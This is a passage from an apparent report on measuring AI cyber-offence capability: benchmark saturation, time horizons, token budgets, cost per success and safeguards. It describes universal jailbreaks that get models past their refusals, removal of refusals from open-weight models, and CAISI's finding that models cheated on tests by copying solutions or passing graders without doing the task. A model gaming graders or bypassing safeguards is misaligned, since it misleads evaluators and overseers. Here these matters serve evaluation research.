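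The Trends Report finds the same split for general ability. Open models trailed the leaders by four months on an index of mostly standard benchmarks and by up to eight months on tests of long tasks. AISI suggests that developers trailing the leaders may tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that open models may be worse at long tasks. If either is right, the four-month figure understates how far behind open models are, and therefore how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best.

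AISI checked whether its selection of short tasks mattered. It had chosen the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones. When it ran all 96 with 20 times the token limit, each open model still matched the same closed model. The four-month and five-month figures don't depend on leaving out the other 26 tasks, but they may still depend on the tasks being short.

### When the best models solve everything

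A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Hacking tests now saturate very quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a product to sell, but the testing company Irregular also reports in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that recent models have mostly saturated its own tasks, including those it had rated as hard.

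Google's 12 hard challenges followed the same pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of them in March 2025, the Gemini 2.5 models solved up to six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each of which simulates a full attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

In one report, a model scored 92% on one set of hacking tests and 0% on another, though Google, its developer, considered both sets difficult. The 11 successes put the model above Google's alert threshold, which is set below the level of serious danger to give warning. Partly because of the 13 failures, Google concluded that the model had not reached that level. This is reasonable, since a full attack is closer to what Google fears than a single exploit.

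### Why trend lines bend

Saturation makes progress look slower than it is, and a test that has just become solvable makes it look faster. Item response theory can explain both effects. Exam designers invented it to compare students who had answered different questions, as *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* explains. It assigns an ability to each test-taker and a difficulty to each question. In a common version,

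**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

where θ is the ability, b is the difficulty and a determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty.

Suppose that every task in a suite has the same difficulty, that a = 1, and that each new model is two units more able than the last. If the first model starts four units below the tasks, five successive models will score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Ability grows at a constant rate, but the scores rise slowly at first, jump 38 points twice and then level off. Commentators could easily mistake the jumps for a breakthrough and the plateau for the end of progress.

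The formula can also convert scores into ability. The best score on AISI's apprentice-level tasks rose from about 9% in late 2023 to 50% in the third quarter of 2025, and then to about 85% in April 2026. With a = 1, ability rose 2.3 units in nearly two years, then 1.7 units in about eight months. On this rough conversion, ability grew about twice as fast in the second period, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't explain the faster rise in scores.

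Evaluators distort the trend in scores further when they replace tasks. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on each of 100 tasks. An evaluator runs every task once, keeps the 50 or so that the model failed, and calls them the new hard suite. The model's score on this suite is 0% because the suite contains only tasks it failed. If the evaluator runs the same model again, it will score about 50% without having improved. An equally good rival would also score about 50%, and would look far better than the first model did at 0%.

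Having the model attempt each task many times before selecting tasks would mostly fix this problem, because a model rarely fails a task 50 times through bad luck. Writing new tasks, as Google did, avoids it. But scores on a suite designed to be too hard for current models will still start near zero and can then only go up.

Retiring easy tasks can make progress look larger or smaller, depending on whether the evaluator recalculates old scores. Suppose that an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 80, and that both totals include 40 tasks that every model solves. Without those 40, the old model solves 10 of 60 (17%) and the new one 40 of 60 (67%), so the gain grows from 30 percentage points to 50. If the evaluator doesn't recalculate the old model's score, the published scores go from 50% to 67%, and the gain shrinks to 17 points.

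### Keep the test or replace it

Evaluators know this and accept that they have to give something up. A fixed suite lets them compare a 2026 model with a 2023 model, but it eventually saturates. If they refresh the suite, it can still separate the best models, but its scores no longer continue the old series. Google retired its other hacking tests because they added "little signal" to the one it kept. Spending money on tests that every new model passes would be hard to justify, even though each retirement ends a series.

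AISI has tried to avoid the choice by keeping its old tasks and limiting every model to 2.5 million tokens per task in its time-horizon estimates. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI continue the series, but the estimates understate what the newest models can do, as AISI acknowledges.

Gekker and colleagues recommend that designers estimate a suite's shelf life in advance, usually include tasks of varying difficulty, and build in some overlap between tasks. A similar overlap between an old suite and its replacement would help connect the two series of scores if the same models took both. Those models would also need to score somewhere in the middle of the range. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges in Google's old set and none of the 13 in the new one. Because the first score is near the maximum and the second is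 the minimum, together they show almost nothing about how much harder the new challenges are. Google would have learned more about that from a few tasks of medium difficulty in the new set than from 13 very hard ones.

According to *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular's scoring system for long attacks goes beyond a total by keeping the scores for distinct skills separate and marking where in the attack the main difficulty lies. That would help readers see why a score changed when the tasks did, but it won't keep the tasks difficult for longer. AISI built its harder ranges after April 2026, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and by 1 December two models had already solved the hardest of them.

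## Task length as a substitute for the percentage

The time horizon is meant to keep results on a single scale when evaluators replace a saturated test suite. It is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, so the headline figure is in minutes or hours. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed it for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and AISI has since applied it to hacking.

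The measure should also keep a suite's mix of easy and hard tasks from affecting the headline number. Suppose a model solves 88% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. On a suite with 60% short, 30% medium and 10% long tasks, it scores 69%. If the shares of short and long tasks are swapped, it scores 31%. But the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is one hour on both suites.

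Task length can substitute for the percentage only if one-hour tasks in one suite are about as hard for the model as one-hour tasks in another. Most of the dispute about time horizons is over whether that is true.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions as the model. For each task, METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.

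The model attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, much like the one from item response theory, but with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty:

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)**

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

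**Horizon at q = 2^((α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β)**

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes and β is 1, so that halving the task length raises the log-odds of success by 1. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 60 / 2^1.39, or about 23 minutes. One newspaper could report that the model can do hour-long tasks, and another that it becomes unreliable on tasks longer than 23 minutes. On the same curve, the horizon is 2.5 minutes at 99% and more than four and a half hours at 10%.

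The gap was even wider for OpenAI's GPT-5. In August 2025 METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The previous records were 1 hour 50 minutes and 20 minutes, so GPT-5 improved on both by about 25%. If β is the same for every model, changing the success threshold multiplies all the horizons by the same factor and does not change the growth rate.

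A horizon is measured in the time tasks take people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. METR says that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the models complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

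*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs consisted entirely of successes or entirely of failures. If the runs had been independent, with METR's fitted success rates, the figure would have been about 60%.

### How fast the horizons grow

AISI's headline estimates for hacking use an 80% threshold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. With those settings, AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for tasks like those in its suite. AISI also fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time and reports how long the horizon takes to double.

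In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 its estimate at 80% success had fallen to 4.7 months. At the 8-month rate, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year and about 23-fold in three years. At the 4.7-month rate, it would grow 5.9-fold in a year and about 200-fold in three years.

AISI's February estimate covers the period from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). AISI's post gives no starting date for the November estimate, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from fitting the trend to a different period. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether they were the start of a faster trend or an isolated jump.

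With so few models in the fit, one unusual release could have produced the whole trend. AISI checked for this by leaving out one model at a time and recalculating. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year. This is good evidence that no single model before Mythos Preview was responsible for the trend. The check doesn't show how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks, because AISI used the same suite throughout.

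METR's results are a better test of whether the rapid progress is an accident of AISI's choice of tasks. AISI calculated from them that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Two organisations with different suites found similar growth, which makes an accident much less likely. The check isn't fully independent, since many of the models were probably the same and METR's suite also includes some cybersecurity tasks.

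METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), on the technology site Paktechstan, reported that the horizon was still growing exponentially, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

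| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | hacking | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, from METR's results, 2026 | software | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| METR, November 2026, as reported by Faisal | software, with longer tasks added | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

### Running out of long tasks

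To locate the 80% point, an evaluator needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. AISI has hardly any left for the newest models. Only six tasks in its suite take an expert eight hours or more (the longest takes 12), and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solve nearly all of them even with the token limit.

Suppose that β is 1. A model that succeeds on 95% of 12-hour tasks then has an 80% horizon of about 35 hours, and one that succeeds on 99% of them has an 80% horizon of about 111 hours. The headline number more than triples, but five runs at each of six such tasks could not reliably tell the two models apart, because even the weaker one would succeed in all 30 independent runs about a fifth of the time. AISI accordingly gives both real models very wide upper error bars.

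METR had the same problem a few months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 4.2 months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. METR had first published 14.5 hours and then corrected an error in its curve fitting, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The correction was much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

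By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

The human times are also least reliable for long tasks, at both METR and AISI. AISI has timed people on about a third of its suite. METR has timed them on a much larger share, and experts set the values for only 29% of its 228 tasks. But when METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. METR's November suite includes much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates. The "working week" for GPT-6 Astra therefore depends heavily on experts' guesses about how long the work would take.

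Long tasks also leave more room for cheating. METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. METR rescores such runs, so the horizon depends partly on how many its reviewers catch.

### Is an hour always an hour?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the relationship between length and difficulty from the data. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite was barely harder for a model than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold.

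The researchers' alternative curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 scores they used. It mainly changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The researchers don't challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart, and when they plotted estimated underlying ability without converting it to human time, the points almost matched METR's. The chart seems to track ability well, even where "minutes" doesn't describe what it measures well.

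AISI's 16-minute figure for Sonnet 4.5 would fall inside the flat stretch if hacking tasks behaved like METR's software tasks. AISI could check this with the results it already has. Nobody can yet do the same check for tasks longer than today's, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue there.

Cotra doubts that the time horizon concept works for very long tasks. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Cotra points out that most software projects of several months are also partly divisible. If they divided perfectly, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and its time horizon would no longer mean much. Cotra thinks projects probably won't divide that well, since dividing up a six-month project might itself take two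 months.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the growth rate of time horizons less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with these errors included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a reported two hours could be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

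If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the time between doublings stays the same. Errors whose relative size changes with task length are more serious because they distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and mean that the true horizons are growing faster than METR estimates.

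### A different suite, a different horizon

METR's larger task suite, from January 2026, partially tested whether the results depend on the tasks. METR recalculated horizons for 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old error bars. But the old suite had 170 tasks and the new one 228, with 155 in common. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the second set of results is therefore not an independent replication. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

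Horizons change far more when the tasks come from a different field. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Nguyen and Fithian note that for video understanding, METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes a person and whether AI succeeds at it. A horizon therefore makes little sense there. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark, which depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks.

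With a time horizon, an evaluator can no longer raise the headline number just by adding easy tasks of the same kind, and models from different years can be shown on the same chart. But choosing another kind of task can still produce a very different horizon. The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon itself, and a government deciding how often to update its advice can use it without knowing whether today's horizon is two hours or four.

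### The chart and the office

Many people read METR's chart as a forecast about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing it with the implication that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects this reading on its page. The human completion times it uses come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and models do worse when the work is messy or when people judge the whole result instead of software checking part of it.

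In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google.

Part of the gap may come from the comparison, because Naam derived the longer horizons from the models' scores on a separate index of AI capability, whereas METR measured the shorter ones. That conversion has its own errors. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. The model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 23 minutes. If impossible tasks were added until they made up 15% of the suite at every length,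 the model would have to solve 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would drop to about nine minutes.

Even so, a gap of 33 or 41 times is too large to attribute to impossible tasks without good evidence. Faisal reports that OpenAI also found that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original suite. This problem may affect hacking less than office work, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

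## Test conditions: answer format, computing budget and safeguards

The same model can get different scores on nominally the same test if evaluators change the answer format, the computing budget, the software around the model or the safeguards. Such a change can affect the score more than a new generation of models does.

### Three figures from one virology test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well AI models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In April 2025 OpenAI included a version of it in the model report for o3, then its newest reasoning model. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology.

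Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the tie between o3 and o1 depended on the answer format. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder format, which requires the model to identify all the correct answers, though it published this advice only after OpenAI's report came out. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

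A third figure for o3 sounds much more alarming. According to METR, the model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

| Figure for o3 | Percentage of what | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | questions | pick one correct answer |
| 44% | questions | identify all the correct answers |
| 94% | experts who did worse than o3 | identify all the correct answers |

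All three can be true because a model can get most questions wrong and still beat nearly all the experts, as long as the experts get even more wrong. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on a text-only version of the test. If experts did about as well on the full test, o3's 44% was roughly double a typical expert's score.

The 94% doesn't show how far ahead o3 was, since an expert who lost by one point counts the same as one who lost by thirty. The 59% shouldn't be compared with any expert score, because the experts took the harder version. The same problem arose when Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart of results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They note in the caption that the chart overstates the model's performance relative to the experts on this test, because Google had used the easier one-answer format.

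A simple calculation shows why the answer format matters so much. Suppose each question has five statements. A guesser has a 20% chance of picking the single correct one, but only about a 3% chance (1 in 32) of correctly marking all five as true or false. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right 44% of the time (0.85⁵). At 81% per statement, that falls to 35%. A gap of four percentage points per statement would therefore be enough to produce the nine-point gap between o3 and o1.

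Reed and colleagues suggest that the models tied at 59% because the easier version was saturated. 59% would be a strangely low ceiling, though it is possible if many of the remaining questions were flawed or extremely hard. The tie could also be partly luck, because on a test of about 280 questions, two models with the same score could differ by up to eight points in their true success rates. OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole drop from 59% to 44%.

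These results are for 2025 models that OpenAI has since replaced, but new versions of the test keep appearing. Reflection's text-only version leaves out 172 of the 279 questions, so a score on it isn't comparable with any of the figures above. OpenAI handled such a change well in the same o3 report, when it converted another biology test from multiple choice to open-ended questions and clearly told readers.

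### Bigger budgets and better tools

In a hacking test, a run ends when the model succeeds or reaches a limit, so a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

The scaffold affects how much a model can do with a given number of tokens. In the two weeks of work that added nearly 10 percentage points to a model's success rate, AISI improved the model's instructions and command-line tool, and redesigned the agent to cope better with long tasks. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that AISI's unoptimised scaffold needed. If a run with the old scaffold cost $10, an attacker would spend $40 per success. With the new scaffold, the attacker would spend about $5 per success, even though the success rate would still be 25%.

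Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to run models for longer, because most models soon got stuck and wasted the extra tokens. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers joint work with Irregular, reports that recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

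AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

**Success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)**

Here b is the gain from each doubling of the token budget, and a sets the starting level. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 percentage points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens per run. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

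Larger computing budgets also raise scores on cyber ranges. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

The 59% is a relative increase, not a gain in percentage points. On the 32-step range "The Last Ones", Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. That is about 60% more steps, but the share of the range completed rose from 31% to 50%, a gain of 19 percentage points.

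The budget has an even larger effect on the share of runs that finish the range. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview would have finished none of its ten attempts instead of three, and it would not have made news as the first AI model to take over the whole network.

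When AISI published those results in April 2026, Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. A later paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), covers results for five models on the range, including the newer Mythos checkpoint. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer Mythos checkpoint had levelled off with most of the steps completed, and the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score. On AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Those scores are therefore minimum estimates of what the models can do.

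A tight token limit lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. The relationship varies a lot from task to task, but it means that a cap rules out the longest tasks first, which lowers estimates of time horizons. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget can hide much of the progress between them.

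Readers can't apply a standard correction to an old score, because the benefit of extra computing differs so much between tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a test of expert mathematics. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit. This is plausible, and it suggests that results from hacking tests may not carry over to written biology questions.

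### Being told that an answer is wrong

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting added 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it.

Even the 9 points reflect lenient scoring. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or only the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. They had also removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which was sensible, since a model with feedback and 999 tries could try each option until it found the right one.

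In its hacking tests, AISI told models when they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic for a break-in. But someone following bad laboratory advice may not find out until the experiment fails, so a biology test with instant feedback would probably overstate how much the model could help.

### What a success costs

If a model can keep trying, a low success rate may only mean that each success is expensive. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expense directly:

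**Expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs**

The average cost of a success is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. On one of Irregular's hacking challenges, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model of late 2025 succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 each. So a success cost $3.81 / 0.017, or about $224. Plenty of criminals can afford that, even though most readers would take a 1.7% success rate to mean that the model can't do the task.

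Constantin reports the typical cost of the runs in which two OpenAI models took over the network in the UK's hardest cyber range.

| Test | Success rate | Cost of a run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 (average) | $224 |
| Irregular, moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 (average) | $965 |
| AISI, Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% (12 of 12) | $168 (median) | about $168 |
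| AISI, Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 100% (11 of 11 completed) | $429 (median) | about $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% success rate and the older model's 1.7% correspond to similar costs per success. The comparison is only rough, because the tasks are very different and a median is not an average. But it shows that a success rate is a poor guide to what an attacker would have to pay. It also shows that prices are falling fast, since taking over an entire defended network in late 2026 cost less than solving one cryptography challenge a year earlier.

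According to Constantin's headline, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the test "in five hours". That run was the fastest of 12 and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours, so a defender who planned around the headline would expect attacks to be about three times as fast as the typical run.

The $224 is an average, and an attacker could easily spend more. The formula for repeated attempts gives someone with $224 to spend on the cryptography challenge about a 63% chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% would take 175 runs and about $670.

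An estimate based on very few successes is also extremely uncertain. If the 1.7% came from one success in 60 runs, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate would run from 0.04% to 8.9%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $43 to about $9,000.

The spending limit an evaluator sets for each run also affects the cost per success. In Irregular's second challenge, the average run cost $40.18 but the average successful run cost only $7.15, because successful runs stop when the model reaches the goal, while failed runs continue until they hit the limit. If no successful run had cost more than $10, an attacker who stopped every run at that point would have paid about $240 per success instead of $965. AISI and Irregular both found that as the budget grows, the cost per success falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra money goes to runs that have already gone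 wrong. The lowest cost per success across budgets is the most useful figure to publish, since a sensible attacker would look for it too.

Cost matters most for criminals who can attack many targets or retry freely. Reliability matters more for a state-backed group with one chance at a particular system, because a failure can cause a diplomatic row and the price of the tokens is trivial by comparison. Irregular argues that the criminals deserve more attention because expert groups can already carry out targeted attacks. AI could change the number of less capable groups that can run complex attacks on a large scale.

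Irregular also treats a success rate of zero as a likely sign of a real limit to what the model can do. This is reasonable if the evaluator has spent thousands of dollars on attempts, but not if it has spent little. If a model fails 50 runs at $4 each, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, and a success could cost as little as $56 on average. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 in tokens is much stronger evidence of a limit than failure after $2.

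A dollar figure goes out of date faster than a success rate because developers keep cutting their prices. Publishing token counts as well would let readers update it. The dollar figure also leaves out much of what affects the cost of a real attack. An attacker's scaffold may be worse or better than the evaluator's, and defenders will often make each success more expensive. Any safeguards on the model also add to the cost.

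### With and without safeguards

Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its safeguards off, did well enough on Zero Energy for AISI to consider the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Safeguards could have hidden that ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A score that counts refusals as failures doesn't separate the tasks a model refused from those it tried and failed.

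Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks with its safeguards off, but refuses nine requests in ten with them on, regardless of difficulty. Its score for an ordinary customer drops to 6%. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how much the model would help an attacker who knows how to get around the safeguards.

Such attackers exist, so the 6% is not an upper limit on the risk. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer a whole range of requests it should refuse. With AISI's jailbreaks, models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as if they had no safeguards. In the invented example, someone with a jailbreak this good would get close to 60% again.

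A useful measure of safeguards is therefore how much effort a jailbreak takes. AISI tested requests related to biological misuse on two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Seven hours is a real obstacle for an amateur, but a criminal group has to pay for the work only once. If an expert charges $200 an hour and the jailbreak leads to 100 successful attacks, it adds about $14 to the cost of each. The developer can raise the cost per attack considerably by fixing the weakness or banning the account before all 100 attacks succeed.

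AISI also found much weaker protection outside biology. A developer's figure for resistance to biological requests is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model resists requests for help with hacking. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. Their resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into preventing jailbreaks.

Developers now often report resistance to jailbreaks separately from capability. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also trained the model so that it can refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A test with safeguards on could therefore give different scores for different customers, and an evaluator with an ordinary account would not see the stricter refusals.

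For open-weight models, a score measured with safeguards on is much less informative about what an attacker could do. Reflection reports that Beam, its first open-weight model, refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests in the form people download. But AISI found that simple, cheap techniques can remove a model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off any additional monitoring. The developer can't fix this in copies people have already downloaded. The 88.9% figure is still useful to a business that wants to install Beam for its customers, but capability scores from a version without refusals would be a better guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

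Neither a high score with safeguards off nor a low score with them on shows by itself whether the public is in danger. For a model that only the developer can run, a reader needs both scores and an estimate of how hard the safeguards are to bypass. The score without safeguards is also the relevant one if somebody steals the model or the developer's own staff misuse it.

### Successes that shouldn't count

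A high score can also come from a fault in the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, searched the records of its past tests for cheating by models. Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds of cheating. In some runs the model looked up the answer, for example in a published solution to an old hacking challenge. In others it passed the automatic grading without doing what the task was meant to test.

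Successful cheating was rare on most tests. It accounted for between 0.1% and 0.3% of recorded runs on two public tests, one of hacking and one of software repair, and 4.8% on CAISI's internal test of exploiting known software flaws. CAISI presents all these figures as lower bounds.

The percentages are shares of all runs, including failures, so they understate the share of successes that involved exploiting loopholes. CAISI's summary doesn't give the success rate on the internal test. If models had succeeded in 20% of runs, 4.8% of runs would be almost a quarter of the successes, compared with 8% if they had succeeded in 60%. Several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing or removing those tasks might fix most of the problem.

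CAISI used an AI tool to search the records for cases, and people then checked each success it flagged. The tool may have missed some cases. The number of runs also varied by model, so the records can't show which model cheats most. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes, which is a reason to expect more invalid successes as models get better at finding loopholes.

Cutting off internet access would stop models from looking up solutions online, but it would also make the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet and looking up published descriptions of software flaws is a normal part of hacking. Copying the answer to a competition puzzle is not realistic, because no such answer exists for a real company's network. An evaluator can leave the internet on and check successful runs for copied answers, or turn it off and accept that the score may be too low.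 The two scores measure slightly different skills, so readers need to know which option the evaluator chose.

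## Hacking tests in different settings: isolated challenges, open networks and hardened networks

Internet access is only one way a hacking test can differ from a real attack. Tests range from short puzzles to simulations of a whole company, and a model can score 100% on one kind and 0% on another.

| Setting | What the model has to do | What makes it easier than a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenge | exploit a weakness in one target | the designers put the weakness there |
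| Exploit for a known flaw | turn a flaw in real software into a working attack | the model doesn't have to find the flaw |
| Undefended range | carry out a long attack on a simulated network | the designers left a route through, and nobody is watching |
| Hardened range | find its own route past security controls | nobody responds to the attack |
| Live system | cope with real defenders, users and monitoring | nothing, though security may be poor |

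Each setting is closer to a real attack than the one before it, but it isn't always harder. Many real companies have weaker security than the best-defended simulated ones.

### Isolated challenges

AISI started by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that it moved on to ranges because the challenges were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do.

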